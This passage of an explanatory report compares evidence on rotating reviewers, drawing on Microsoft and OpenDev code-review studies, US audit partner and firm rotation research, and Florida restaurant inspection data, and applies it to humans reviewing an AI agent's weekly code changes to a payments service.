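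They ran the program on about 1.5 million comments from five projects, including Office and the search engine Bing. When people reviewed a file for the first time, 32% to 37% of their comments were useful, depending on the project. For people who had reviewed the file before, the figure was 65% to 71%. It kept rising until a reviewer had seen the file about five times, and then levelled off between 70% and 80%.

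Having changed a file before made less difference than having reviewed it. Bing had the largest gap of the five projects, with 71% of comments useful when the reviewer had changed the file before and 60% when they had not. In Exchange the gap was one percentage point. Reviewers who had changed a file ten times did no better than those who had changed it once. Bosu and colleagues suspect that reviewing looks more important because many teams let newcomers review code before they may edit it, so anyone making a first edit has usually reviewed the file already. The smaller difference from editing is still encouraging for agent projects, where reviewers may never write any code.

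The levelling off gives a rough idea of how long a newcomer's disadvantage lasts. If every Friday batch touched the same few files of the payments service, a dedicated reviewer would be less than fully useful for about five of the 50 reviews. With a new reviewer every ten weeks, about 25 reviews would be done by someone who was not yet fully useful. But Bosu and colleagues counted reviews of each file rather than of the whole project. In a service with 200 files, some will come up once a month and others once a year, so a reviewer could finish a ten-week term having seen most of them fewer than five times or not at all.

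On the same curve, the share of useful comments does not fall through about 20 earlier reviews of a file, which hints that reviewers do not grow careless with long tenure. However, the share covers only the comments reviewers wrote, so it does not measure what they missed. A reviewer who once made ten comments on a file and now makes two good ones would score very well even if they missed more problems than before.

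The measure is also unfair to newcomers. In the interviews, developers rated comments as not useful if they concerned old code that happened to be in the changed files and nobody was going to act on them soon. They said the same of questions that reviewers asked to understand the code. In week 31 of the payments example, a new reviewer found the wrong exchange rate by asking about an old routine. If the retailer had fixed the rate later in a separate change, the program might well have counted that question as not useful. Bosu and colleagues therefore measured the disadvantages of being new fairly well, but they could have missed much of the benefit of a fresh look.

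The comparison between first-time and returning reviewers also has a selection problem. People who give good comments on a file are more likely to be invited to review it again, so some of the difference between the two groups may have existed from the start.

### A contrary result from open source

*What Makes a Code Review Useful to OpenDev Developers?* (Turzo and Bosu, 2023), a later study, did not find the same advantage. It examined OpenDev, an open-source community formerly known as OpenStack. The researchers classified 2,500 review comments by hand, and 160 developers answered a survey about which kinds they valued. The researchers then used those answers to score each comment, so one about a functional fault counted for more than one about spacing.

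The usefulness of a reviewer's comments was significantly related to their general experience of writing code for the project, but not to their earlier work on the file as author or reviewer. A sample of 2,500 comments could miss a small effect, but it should have detected a doubling like the one at Microsoft unless very few of the reviewers were new to the files. The scoring may partly explain the difference. OpenDev developers rated questions 3.99 out of 5 on average, higher than comments on documentation or code organisation. If newcomers ask more questions, they will look much better by this standard than by Microsoft's.

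Turzo and Bosu also looked at how often the same author and reviewer had worked together, which is closer to the position of a dedicated reviewer than anything in the ownership studies. The more reviews a pair had shared, the less useful the comments were, and the researchers recommend discouraging frequent pairings. The reviewer may pay less attention over time, or the author may learn to satisfy only what that reviewer checks. The decline could also be harmless, because an author who has learned from a reviewer makes fewer mistakes and leaves only small things to mention. This last explanation leads to the opposite advice from the first two, and choosing between them would require a count of the faults that the pair let through.

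Neither study provides such a count. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) argues from experience at Microsoft that reviews often miss the functional problems that should stop a change, and that effective reviewing takes people with specific skills. In the OpenDev sample, fewer than one in five comments concerned a functional problem. Twice as many useful comments may therefore lead to tidier code and better documentation but catch only a few more of the faults that would make a customer pay twice.

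### When only one person knows the code

Many companies use software that suggests a reviewer for each change by looking up who wrote or reviewed the files before. This makes sense if familiar reviewers comment more usefully, but people also learn the code by reviewing it. Always choosing the expert gives most of the work to the person who learns little from it, and leaves the project without others who know the code well when that person leaves.

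This risk is common even without such software. Greiler and colleagues found that almost three quarters of the files in the Office releases they studied each had one person who had made nearly all the changes. They also point out that developers work hard to understand code but rarely write down what they learn, so much of that knowledge is lost when they leave.

In *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation*, Hajari, Malmir and Mirsaeedi (2023) looked for a way to choose reviewers that avoids this. With the software engineering researcher Peter Rigby, they used the history of real projects to simulate different rules for assigning reviews. They measured how much expertise the reviewers brought to each change, how unevenly the work was spread, and how many files were at risk because too few people would know them if someone left.

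Ordinary reviewing reduced the number of files at risk because it spread knowledge, even though a few people did most of the reviews. Rules that favoured a file's owners as reviewers increased that number by concentrating knowledge in a small core group. WhoDo, an existing system that takes developers' workload into account, also increased the number of files at risk. It sent reviews to people who were not committed enough to the project, and they presumably soon left and took what they had learned with them.

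The researchers' own method weighs expertise, workload and the risk of departures together. In the simulation, it raised expertise during reviews by 3%, reduced the concentration of work by 12% and reduced the number of files at risk by 28%. This suggests that a large team can spread knowledge without sending changes to reviewers who don't understand them. The gain comes from choosing who learns the code, which a random rotation would not do. It might repeat WhoDo's mistake by spreading knowledge to people who will soon leave.

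The simulation can't show what the substitute reviewers would have noticed, because they never did the reviews. "Expertise" here describes only who was present, and Hajari and colleagues could not observe whether more faults would have reached customers. The 28% also depends on how much contact with a file counts as knowing it. Microsoft's reviewers took about five reviews to reach their best, so someone who has reviewed a file once is a poor replacement for the person who has maintained it for a year.

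Bosu and colleagues made a compatible recommendation. They had shown that newcomers' comments were much less useful, but they advised against leaving newcomers out of reviews, because then nobody new would learn the code. They proposed that each change should also have one or two experienced reviewers. This is close to shadowing, and it takes more hours per change than either a dedicated reviewer or a simple rotation.

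### When an agent is the author

All of these studies measured code written by people. When an agent writes everything, their ownership figures no longer show whether any person understands the code. If the records name the agent as the author, it has made 100% of the changes to the payments service and there are no minor contributors. By the measures used on Windows, this would be some of the best-owned code in the company. If the records instead name the employee who opened each pull request, that employee appears to be the owner but may have read very little of the code.

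One could also see the agent as a minor contributor, even though it makes all the changes. If it starts each week with no memory of the last, it resembles the Windows developers who came from a neighbouring component and were generally skilled but didn't know why this part was the way it was. Bird recommended that someone experienced with the code review such developers' changes more closely, which favours a dedicated reviewer. An agent with good notes might be more like an owner. The studies don't show which comparison is closer, but a retailer can get some idea by asking the agent in week 31 why the service keeps payment reference numbers for seven days.

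In either case, losing a dedicated reviewer does more harm than it would on a human team, where the author also knows the code. If nobody else reads the agent's work, then from the first week, the reviewer's departure would leave no person who knows any of the files. The GitHub data on who reviews and edits agents' work suggest that having only one reader is common.

Rotation reduces that risk but makes non-ownership more likely. Five people who each approve ten weeks of changes could share responsibility as the Office engineers do, but only if somebody is in charge of the service throughout and hears about every change.

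A less demanding protection is to keep the dedicated reviewer and give every fifth review to the same second person. By week 25, the second reviewer would have done five reviews, about the number after which Microsoft's reviewers stopped improving on a file they kept seeing. The second reviewer would know the files the agent changed most often fairly well but barely know the rest, so they would need to spend some of their review time on code the agent had not recently changed. They would also read the refund routine without having previously approved it.

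## Rotation of audit partners and audit firms

People on software teams often change projects for reasons that also affect the number of faults. American audit firms, by contrast, have had to replace their senior reviewers at fixed intervals for decades, so many of their changes happened only because a time limit ran out. In an audit, an outside accounting firm checks a company's yearly accounts. A lead partner runs the work, staff do most of the checking, and a review partner from the same firm goes over the lead partner's judgements. A lead partner who comes back each year starts from figures they have already approved, as the dedicated reviewer of the payments service does.

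### The five-year limit in the United States

American accountants adopted partner rotation in 1978 as a cheaper alternative to making companies change audit firms. Winn (2014), in *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, traces the idea to a series of corporate scandals. In 1977, Senator Lee Metcalf warned that an accounting firm with a long connection to a company could come to identify with its managers, and he mentioned requiring companies to change firms as one remedy. The accountants' professional body set up a commission that concluded a firm could get the same advantages by changing the people on the audit.

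Lead partners could then stay for up to seven years. After the energy company Enron went bankrupt, Congress tightened the limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Under the detailed rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2003), lead and review partners must leave after five consecutive years and stay away from the client for another five. Other partners with a large say in the audit may stay for seven consecutive years and must then take two off.

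Years as review partner count towards a partner's five-year limit, and moving to another audit firm doesn't restart the count. According to the SEC staff's answers, which PwC (2003) reproduces, a lead partner who joins a new firm after three years with a client may serve that client for only two more, because one purpose of the rule is to get a fresh look. The SEC also applied the new limit to review partners a year later than to lead partners, so a client whose two partners had both stayed too long didn't have to lose them at the same time.

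As with the payments service, the case for the limit is independence and a fresh look, and the case against it is the loss of knowledge about the client. Many of the large audit firms supported the aim of rotation but emphasised continuity and often asked for shorter breaks, which would also have suited their business.

People also disagreed about how partners would behave just before they left. An outgoing partner has a reason to be careful, because a successor will soon read the files. But Harvey Pitt, a former SEC chairman whom Winn quotes, described a worst case in which an auditor doesn't know where the problems are in the first two years and no longer cares in the last one or two. Under a five-year limit, that could spoil four of the five years.

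### What a new lead partner costs

The best data on these claims come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to inspect audit firms. It collects audit partners' names and hours, which outsiders could not see. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses these records to study 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, a total of 17,903 client-years. Lead partners changed 3,852 times within the same firm, 2,385 of them at the five-year limit. This working paper has the detailed tables, and the researchers published a revised version, *On the economics of mandatory audit partner rotation and tenure*, in 2021.

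For most outcomes, Gipper and colleagues compared each client with itself in other years. This prevents lasting differences between clients from biasing the result, as they could if a firm gave its best partners to its hardest clients. Compared with the third year of a partner's term, the whole audit took about 2.2% more hours in the first year and 0.9% more in the second. Total hours in years four and five did not differ detectably from year three.

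The median audit took 6,530 hours, so the 2.2% increase is about 145 hours. The lead partner's time rose by 2.8% in the first year, or only about eight hours for the median partner. Other people must therefore have done most of the extra work, perhaps because staff were explaining the client to the new partner or changing procedures at the partner's request. A retailer that counts only the time a new reviewer spends learning the context would likewise underestimate the total time a handover takes if colleagues have to answer questions.

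Over the first two years, a new lead partner adds only about 3% of one year's hours in total, or 0.6% of the hours in a five-year term. The true figure is higher if partners are still learning in year three. People who had become partners more recently themselves worked about 5% more hours in their first year with a client than in their third, while the difference was close to zero for longer-serving partners. Experience as a partner seems to shorten the time it takes to learn a particular client.

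The lead partner's own hours fell much more at the end of the term than they rose at the start. They were about 5% below the baseline in year four and 15% below it in year five, which is about 45 hours less for the median partner. Review partners' hours were about 8% lower in their own fifth year. Partners may need less time because they know the client, or they may be checking less thoroughly. Hours alone can't show which.

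### Old errors come to light after a change

Gipper and colleagues used about ten measures to test whether audit quality suffered. One was the size of a client's accruals, the parts of its reported profit that are not yet cash. Accruals include estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Unusually large ones can be a sign that managers have made the accounts look better than they should. They also looked at warnings that a client might go out of business, reports of weak financial controls, two scores for the risk of fraud, and problems that inspectors later found in the audit.

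Almost none of these changed steadily with the partner's tenure. The result for accruals is the most precise, since the study could have detected a change as small as 0.07% of the client's assets per year of tenure. Partners seemed to improve over time in the simplest analysis, but not after the researchers accounted for more of the differences between clients.

The exception was restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. A researcher can date a restatement by the year of the faulty accounts or the year the company announces the correction. In the payments example, the first method would date the refund error to week 6 and the second to week 31. Faulty accounts were about equally common throughout a partner's term, but companies announced more corrections in the two years after a change of partner. In the first year after a change at the five-year limit,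 an announcement was 1.4 percentage points more likely than in year three, a fairly large increase given the average of 5.9% across all years.

The published version concludes that there is "little support" for a fresh-look benefit, which seems slightly too negative. A new partner who notices an old mistake would affect when a restatement is announced, but would have little effect on most of the other measures, which describe the current year's accounts or audit. Announced restatements are the study's closest measure to the fault that the new payments reviewer found, and they increased, as advocates of rotation would expect. The increase is unlikely to be a chance result of testing many measures, because the statistical evidence is strong and an earlier study by Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans found the same pattern in different data. However, the client's own accountants can also discover errors,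 so the new partner may not be responsible for every extra announcement.

Reports of weak controls may show a similar effect. They were 1.3 percentage points more likely in the first year after a change at the term limit than in the third year, and the average rate was 2.9%. A test for a steady trend over five years would easily miss a rise that lasts only one year.

There are also reasons to doubt that quality holds up as well as the averages suggest:

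- The evidence from inspections is imprecise. PCAOB inspectors examined only 1,558 of the client-years and found a serious shortcoming in 34% of them. The estimated trend is close to zero, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points between years one and five to a rise of about nine.
- Poor partners may not reach year five. In the year before an unexplained early departure, severe inspection findings were almost 14 percentage points more likely. If audit firms remove partners after bad audits, those who remain will be better than average, which could hide a gradual decline among the partners who stay.
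- Nobody in the study stayed for more than five years. The researchers point out that they can't tell whether five years is the best limit, or whether a longer one would have done just as well.

The last of these is a serious limitation for agent projects. A lead partner completes five yearly audits in a term, while the dedicated payments reviewer completes five reviews by the end of week 5. The two jobs differ too much for the number of reviews or months to carry over directly.

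### Shadowing, and the benefit it may hide

Audit firms prepare for partner changes they know are coming. At large clients, the incoming partner often shadows the outgoing one, sometimes starting up to two years before taking over.

Gipper and colleagues could not observe shadowing directly, but the partners' hours are consistent with it. At large clients, the combined hours of all partners were about 4% higher in year five than in year three, even though the outgoing lead partner worked about 16% fewer hours. The new lead partner then spent no more hours in year one than a partner in year three. At small clients, the combined hours did not rise in year five, and the new lead partner spent almost 6% more hours in year one. The researchers had to piece this evidence together because the PCAOB recorded all partners' hours until 2011 and only the lead partner's afterwards.

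Shadowing probably partly explains why a change of partner causes so little disruption, and may also explain why the benefit of a fresh look seems so small. In CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), Gipper says a likely reason for the lack of a visible benefit is the resources that audit firms put into smoothing the change.

This could happen in two ways. A successor who spots an error while shadowing will mention it before taking over, so the correction counts towards the outgoing partner's last year. The fresh look has then worked, but comparing the years before and after the change would not show it. Alternatively, the outgoing partner may explain why each past decision was sensible, and the successor may accept a wrong assumption along with the explanation. Shadowing has then removed some of the benefit of a fresh look, but the comparison would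 give much the same result.

Suppose the new payments reviewer shadows the old one from week 28 to week 30. If the newcomer reads the refund routine alone and asks about the exchange rate in week 29, the discovery comes two weeks earlier than it would have without shadowing. If the old reviewer first says that refunds have always worked this way, the newcomer may never ask. The retailer could reduce this risk by having the newcomer read the code and write down questions before the old reviewer explains it. It should also record who raised each problem so that it can tell later whether changing reviewers helped.

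### Effort in the last year before a change

Shadowing is unlikely to be the only reason outgoing partners work fewer hours. The lead partner's hours also fell by about 16% at small clients, where the evidence for shadowing is weakest. To test whether the approaching rotation itself reduces effort, Winn asked experienced US auditors to divide their time among several clients. Some learned that they would have to leave one of these clients after the current year, while others expected to stay. She also varied how likely a PCAOB inspection was.

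Auditors who expected to leave a client planned less time for it and seemed to move that time to their next client. They also spent a larger share of the time they kept for the current client on documentation, and a smaller share on examining the accounts and talking to the client's managers. Better documentation would help a successor, but less examination could let errors through. The participants said afterwards that they believed outgoing partners work slightly harder than usual, so people's own descriptions of how they behave before a handover may not be reliable.

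A high risk of inspection offset the drop in planned effort and also led auditors who were staying to plan more time. The approaching rotation had no detectable effect on the size of the correction auditors would demand from the client, which was Winn's measure of independence. These were choices in an exercise, whereas real partners face deadlines and answer to colleagues. But the experiment avoids the selection problems of the hours data, and both suggest that outgoing partners do less work.

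Rotating reviewers every ten weeks on the payments service means four handovers, each preceded by a period in which the reviewer knows that someone else will soon be responsible for the project. An outside engineer could counteract this by checking a few approved changes at random, provided the reviewers don't know which weeks the engineer will choose.

### Replacing one person or the whole firm

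When a client replaces its audit firm, the new firm brings its own partners, staff and procedures, so nobody on the audit has worked on the client's accounts before. Gipper and colleagues examined 431 such switches, as well as cases where the lead and review partners both changed but the firm stayed the same.

In their model, the coefficient for a new firm's first five-year period is 0.103, and an interaction term reduces this by 0.016 for each year of the lead partner's tenure. The effect of a switch in the first year is therefore 0.103 − 0.016 = 0.087. Because the model uses logarithms of hours, this corresponds to about 9.1% more hours. The same method gives the other figures for new firms and for simultaneous changes of both partners.

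| Who is new | Compared with | Total hours | Audit fees | Announced restatements | Inspection findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead partner | Third year of a term | +2.2% | −1.4% | +1.4 points | −3.7 points* |
| Lead and review partners | Other first years | +1.2%* | −1.2%* | +2.1 points | +1.7 points* |
| Whole audit firm | Other first years | +9.1% | −14.7% | −0.3 points* | +14.4 points |

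Points are percentage points. An asterisk marks a change whose coefficient was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The last two rows show effects beyond those of an ordinary first year.

At the median client, a new firm spends about 600 more hours in its first year than an audit normally takes when only a partner is new. The excess shrinks over time, but over five years it totals more than a quarter of a year's work, compared with about 3% for a new lead partner. The lead partner's own hours did not rise detectably after a switch, so staff probably spent most of the extra time learning the client and setting up procedures.

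Replacing one person therefore adds far fewer hours than replacing everyone. The quality results also favor replacing one person, because inspectors found serious shortcomings more often in a new firm's first year, although the model shows no excess by the fourth. New firms also reported weak controls more often, which is harder to interpret. Gipper and colleagues suggest that new firms do this because they are unfamiliar with the client, but Gipper and colleagues treat the same increase as evidence of a fresh look when both partners change. The weaknesses are in the client's controls, so a new firm could well be reporting real problems that the previous firm missed.

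Some of the apparent effect of a new firm may come from the kind of clients that choose to switch. In the year before a switch, audits already took about 8.5% more hours than usual, and clients were more likely to have faulty accounts and weak controls, which need more checking whichever firm does the audit. The inspection result is also less certain than the result for hours, because it compares different clients and the PCAOB tends to inspect audits it considers risky.

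Changing both partners at once is probably the more useful comparison for anyone considering rotation. Hours rose by only about 1%, which could be chance, and announced restatements were about two percentage points more likely than in other first years. Two newcomers may find more old errors than one if the staff and their files remain. The published version describes changes to several team members as more disruptive, but most of the disruption in the working paper's figures comes with a new firm.

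The effect of replacing the payments service's reviewer depends heavily on what stays behind. If one person does all the reviews and keeps the reasons in their head, replacing that person is more like replacing an audit firm than a lead partner. The agent stays, but it corresponds to the client because it is the party under review. The low cost of a new lead partner is relevant only if the retailer has something like the audit staff and their files, such as a second reviewer who knows the service and a usable record of past decisions.

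Planned changes also seem to add less work. When a partner left at the five-year limit, the new partner's first year took about 1.5% more hours than year three. When a partner left early, it took about 4.5% more. Some early departures follow a bad audit, which would increase the work anyway, but an unexpected departure also leaves less time for shadowing. A retailer that never rotates its reviewer will still have to replace that person if they resign, and that unplanned change will add more work than a planned one.

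### China and a smaller American study

Lennox, Wu and Zhang found a clearer benefit from partner rotation in China, using records of audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors require a client to make before it publishes its accounts. According to Winn, who cites an early version of their study, adjustments were more frequent in the outgoing partner's last year and the incoming partner's first year. The first-year increase is consistent with new partners noticing problems that their predecessors missed, while the last-year increase suggests that partners resolve outstanding problems before a successor reads their files.

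An adjustment corrects an error that the auditor caught before publication, while a restatement corrects one that the auditor missed. The Chinese records are therefore more like inspectors' notes from first and later visits to a restaurant, or a code reviewer's comments. If new American partners also catch more errors before publication, the US studies could miss much of the benefit.

Partners in China sign audit reports by name, whereas investors in American companies could not see who the lead partner was during the years that Gipper and colleagues studied. A Chinese partner who leaves errors for a successor to find therefore risks more public embarrassment. This may be why adjustments rose in partners' final year before rotation in China, while American partners cut their hours in theirs. A retailer can easily copy this practice by keeping the reviewer's name on every approval.

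A second US study found no benefit from changing partners. Kuang, Li, Sherwood and Whited searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 for companies that disclosed a change of partner because of the five-year limit, and found 171. According to CPA Practice Advisor, they compared the one or two years before each change with the same period afterwards. Audit quality did not decline with a partner's tenure or improve after the change, and there was some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely in the new partner's first year or two.

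The researchers urged caution about that last result because the sample was small and misstatements are rare. Gipper and colleagues had almost 14 times as many partner changes at the rotation limit and found no significant increase in misstatements in the first year after a change. Companies that mention a change of partner in their filings are also unusual. And if the Chinese pattern held in the United States, auditors would catch more errors than usual both just before and just after a change, so comparing those years would show no effect.

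Studies of longer terms in other countries have had mixed results. According to Winn's summary, Australian partners who had stayed for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a client might fail. In Taiwan, one study found that audit quality rose at first and began to fall after about five years, while another found that it improved with tenure. Most of these partners faced no compulsory limit, so audit firms may have kept them on because the relationship was going well or because the client liked a lenient auditor.

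### The dispute over compulsory changes of firm

Changing partners doesn't change the audit firm's financial interest in the client. The new partner works for the same firm, which wants to keep the same fees and may not want to admit that its earlier audits were wrong. *Disciplining Role of Auditor Tenure and Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (Dordzhieva, 2022) explains that supporters of mandatory firm rotation believe a long relationship creates too strong an economic bond. They also expect an audit firm to work more carefully when it knows that a competitor will soon review the same accounts.

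*A new spin for audit* (Treasury & Risk, 2011) reports that Congress considered mandatory firm rotation after the Enron scandal but settled for rotating partners and staff after heavy lobbying by the accounting industry. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011. Its chairman, James Doty, cited auditors who had let clients backdate important contracts. The board asked for comments on a possible ten-year limit, at a time when the 500 largest public companies had kept the same audit firm for about 21 years on average, according to the accounting firm Armanino.

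Richard Hatfield, an accounting professor at the University of Alabama, and his colleagues compared partner rotation with firm rotation. He told Treasury & Risk that there was little to gain by moving from the first to the second. Winn reports that most studies find no link between keeping an audit firm for a long time and worse audits, which gives little support for a limit. Most of these relationships were voluntary, though, so companies may have kept the firms that did good work.

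Italy and South Korea have both required companies to change audit firms. Their experience is more informative than the American switches because troubled clients make up a smaller share of the companies switching when the law forces every company to change. Cameran, Francis and colleagues studied Italian audits using public data on fees and confidential data on hours from many firms. Gipper and colleagues place that study among those whose results fit the idea that auditors do better once they have had time to get to know a client. In South Korea, Kwon, Lim and Simnett found that new firms had start-up costs and charged low fees at first. That finding makes it less likely that the extra hours after an American switch are only a sign of trouble at the client.

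Compulsory firm rotation may still be worthwhile. Catching one enormous fraud could justify some extra hours at thousands of ordinary companies, and a study of average audits would probably miss that benefit because such frauds are rare. But the known costs are considerable, and the supposed benefit depends on outsiders looking at the work. Winn's experiment suggests that the prospect of an inspection can put some of the same pressure on auditors without replacing them.

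Dordzhieva describes the European Union as having adopted compulsory firm rotation, but CPA Practice Advisor describes the EU rule as a duty to invite bids from other audit firms after ten years, which would allow the existing firm to win again. In July 2013, the US House of Representatives passed a bill to stop the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation, and the United States has instead kept its limit on how long a partner can serve.

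The same choice arises for the outside evaluators whom AI companies pledged in 2026 to embed in their organisations, and for the yearly audits in Illinois's bill SB 315. A promise of access or a yearly audit requirement does not by itself limit how long the same person may lead the work. If lawmakers or companies want such a limit, the evidence from accounting favours replacing the lead evaluator after a planned handover and keeping the rest of the team.

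## New and returning restaurant inspectors in Florida

Audit partners put in fewer hours late in their terms, but time records can't show whether they also notice less. Restaurant inspection reports are more direct evidence of what a reviewer notices. An inspector marks violations on a fixed list and often returns to the same kitchen months later to go through the list again. A researcher can therefore compare what one inspector reported on the first and second visits with what a new inspector reported on the third.

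*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2014) compares new and returning inspectors using Florida's restaurant inspection records from 2003 to 2010. The final version, published in a law and economics journal (Jin and Lee, 2018), has the same main results. The sample contains 426,831 inspections of 60,976 restaurants by 358 inspectors. Visits were unannounced and usually about six months apart at each restaurant. In 27% of inspections, the inspector was new to the restaurant, meaning that the records contain no earlier visit there by that person.

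### The drop after the first visit

New inspectors reported 9.36 violations per visit, 27% more than the 7.38 that returning inspectors reported. Some of this difference arose because inspectors reported more violations in later years and because some inspectors are much stricter than others. The last column of the table compares a new inspector's first visit with the previous inspector's second visit, after adjusting for the restaurant, the month, each inspector's usual strictness and several other factors.

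| Type of violation | Examples | Returning inspector | New inspector | Raw difference | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Rodents, unsafe wiring | 1.47 | 2.01 | +37% | +17.5% |
| Risk factor | Food at the wrong temperature, unwashed hands | 2.36 | 3.05 | +29% | +14.6% |
| Non-critical | Dirty floors, missing hairnets | 3.54 | 4.31 | +22% | +12.7% |

Most of the decline comes between an inspector's first and second visits. For an inspector who takes over from somebody with four earlier visits, Jin and Lee's model predicts that reported critical violations fall by 0.288 between those visits, or 17.8% of the average of 1.62. They fall by only 0.013, or 0.8% of the average, between the second and third visits. The number jumps back up when the next new inspector arrives.

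The 0.8% figure is probably too low for the early visits, because it comes from a straight line fitted through all of an inspector's return visits, and some inspectors had visited the same restaurant more than 30 times. Letting the line curve changed little. But when Jin and Lee ran the model only on cases in which the last inspector had made at most three visits, the coefficients implied a first drop of 13% to 15% of the average and a further drop of 4.5% on each of the next two visits. The first drop is still by far the largest, but inspectors don't seem to reach their final level on the second visit.

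How long the previous inspector had stayed barely affected what a newcomer found. In the main model, a newcomer who follows an inspector who made ten visits reports only about 1% more critical violations than one who follows an inspector who made a single visit. Undetected problems in these kitchens therefore don't seem to build up the longer an inspector stays.

### Why the timing of the drop matters

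A sudden drop in the number of problems a reviewer finds calls for a different schedule than a slow drop, even if both end at the same level. Suppose a reviewer finds 100 problems in their first review of a project. In one case, they find 82 in every later review. In the other, they find two fewer each time until they reach 82 in the tenth review. The table gives the average number of problems found per review.

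| Reviews before a change of reviewer | Sudden drop | Slow decline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 91 | 99 |
| 5 | 85.6 | 96 |
| 10 | 83.8 | 91 |
| 50 (no change) | 82.4 | 83.8 |

If attention declines slowly, changing the payments reviewer every ten weeks raises the average by about seven problems compared with never changing. If attention drops all at once after a reviewer's first review, the same four handovers raise the average by less than two, because 45 of the 50 reviews are still return visits. In that case, the retailer would do better to keep the dedicated reviewer and occasionally add a single review by someone new to the project. Whether that review happens in week 20 or week 30 would matter little.

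### Diminishing attention and targeted compliance

Jin and Lee consider two main explanations for the pattern, and they lead to different remedies.

Diminishing attention is a change in the inspector. On the first visit, the inspector doesn't know where the restaurant tends to have problems and has to look everywhere. Suppose they find a dirty storeroom and a broken restroom door but nothing wrong with the fridge. Six months later, they go straight to the storeroom and restroom and only glance at the fridge, which may since have stopped cooling properly. This can be a sensible use of limited time, because an area that passed last time is less likely to have a fault, but it can also come from reluctance to contradict their own earlier findings. Jin and Lee don't try to distinguish between these two explanations.

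Targeted compliance occurs when a restaurant adapts to its usual inspector. Suppose that inspector is strict about restrooms and relaxed about food temperature. The owner expects the same person back, so the staff scrub the restroom and neglect the fridge. The inspector may check every item as carefully as before and still find fewer violations, because the restaurant has improved what this inspector is strict about. A new inspector who is stricter about food temperature would probably find the problems with the fridge.

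If restaurants mainly adapt to individual inspectors, the state can remove the personal habits they adapt to by training all inspectors to apply the same standards. This would do little about diminishing attention, because identically trained inspectors could all become less careful after their first visit. Rotation counters both problems, although a restaurant may benefit if the new inspector is lenient where its kitchen is weak.

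### Comparing inspectors' habits across restaurants

To separate the two explanations, Jin and Lee used the fact that an inspector's habits show up in every restaurant they visit. Someone who reports many critical violations everywhere is probably strict about them. In simplified form, the model for each type of violation is:

log(expected violations) = a × New + s(current) + t × [s(current) − s(previous)] + other factors

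"New" is 1 on an inspector's first visit to the restaurant and 0 afterwards. The two s terms are the usual strictness of the current and previous inspectors, estimated from all their inspections. If a restaurant has prepared for a lenient inspector and gets a strict one, the strict inspector should find even more violations than usual, so t should be positive. On a return visit, the current and previous inspectors are the same person, so the t term is zero. The coefficient a is the number of extra violations that new inspectors report even when they are usually as strict as their predecessors, which Jin and Lee attribute to closer attention.

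Inspectors differed widely in strictness, but t was small. An inspector who is 65% stricter than the last one about critical violations has an s that is 0.5 higher. With t at 0.0379, this mismatch multiplies the number of critical violations by e^(0.0379 × 0.5), an increase of 1.9%. The newcomer effect, 12.7% to 17.5%, is many times larger. The mismatch had no detectable effect on risk factors, and the estimate for non-critical violations was slightly negative, perhaps because staff who are busy with critical items neglect the minor ones.

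Jin and Lee attribute 48% to 67% of the raw gap to diminishing attention. They get this range by comparing the adjusted differences for single types of violation with the 27% gap for all types combined. Comparing each type with its own raw gap gives 47% to 58%, so about half is a fair summary.

That half is only what remains after the model accounts for everything it can measure, and nobody timed the inspectors or watched where they looked. The model also measures habits in only three broad categories, so it could miss a restaurant catering to an inspector's particular concern for clean worktops. To check this, Jin and Lee ran the model separately on four frequently cited items. Newcomers still reported more violations of each, but the difference was only 3.8% for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food, compared with 12.7% for all non-critical violations. Targeted compliance may therefore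 matter more than the 1.9% suggests.

Other results make it more plausible that attention varies. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than experienced colleagues, perhaps because their training was fresh. Reported violations fell by almost 4% with each inspection an inspector had already done that day, so the fourth inspection found about 11% fewer than the first. That drop is over half the size of the newcomer effect for critical violations, and a retailer can avoid it for free by having its reviewer review the payments service first on Friday morning.

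### Other reasons newcomers might report more

The gap would be misleading if Florida sent new inspectors to its dirtiest restaurants. Jin and Lee compared each restaurant with itself over time, as Gipper and colleagues did with audit clients. They found that a restaurant with more violations at its last inspection was slightly less likely to get a new inspector next time, although one with more critical violations was slightly more likely to get one. Inspectors mostly worked in a few postcodes near their homes, so which inspector came depended more on staffing than on the state of the kitchen.

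They then used retirements and hirings as a natural experiment. When an inspector retires, many restaurants in the area get a new one, and the condition of their kitchens didn't cause the retirement. They looked at the changes of inspector predicted by recent departures and arrivals in the same subdistrict, and again found that new inspectors reported more violations. The estimated increase in critical violations was 0.27 per visit in both the ordinary comparison and the natural experiment, and the estimate for risk factors barely changed. The estimate for non-critical violations nearly tripled, from 0.39 to 1.14, which suggests that staffing changes also affected the reporting of minor faults in some way other than by giving restaurants a new inspector.

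The other suspicion is regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect. Jin and Lee think this is unlikely because restaurants had little to gain. Only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, the average fine was $861, and a separate office set the amount. An owner willing to pay a bribe would also want to do so on the first visit. These arguments address bribery better than friendliness, but an inspector who has visited a restaurant only once, six months earlier, has had little time to become friendly with its owner.

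Inspectors in Los Angeles have remained lenient even though they change districts every two years. In *Essays in Public Economics and Urban Economics*, Gan (2024) found that 94% of routine inspections ended in an A and 13% scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earns one. A restaurant with a B can pay for another full inspection. The same inspector normally has to carry it out, but it doesn't count in their performance evaluation. Inspectors who had recently done more of these repeat inspections were more likely to choose the smaller of two possible deductions when it would secure an A, but only if the restaurant was entitled to ask for a repeat.

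Gan also cites evidence that inspectors go easier on restaurants they have visited repeatedly, and rotation could help with that. But a newcomer has the same reason as their predecessor to avoid work that managers don't give credit for. If sending back a pull request takes the payments reviewer an uncredited evening, a replacement will also be tempted to approve it.

### Random assignment or uniform standards

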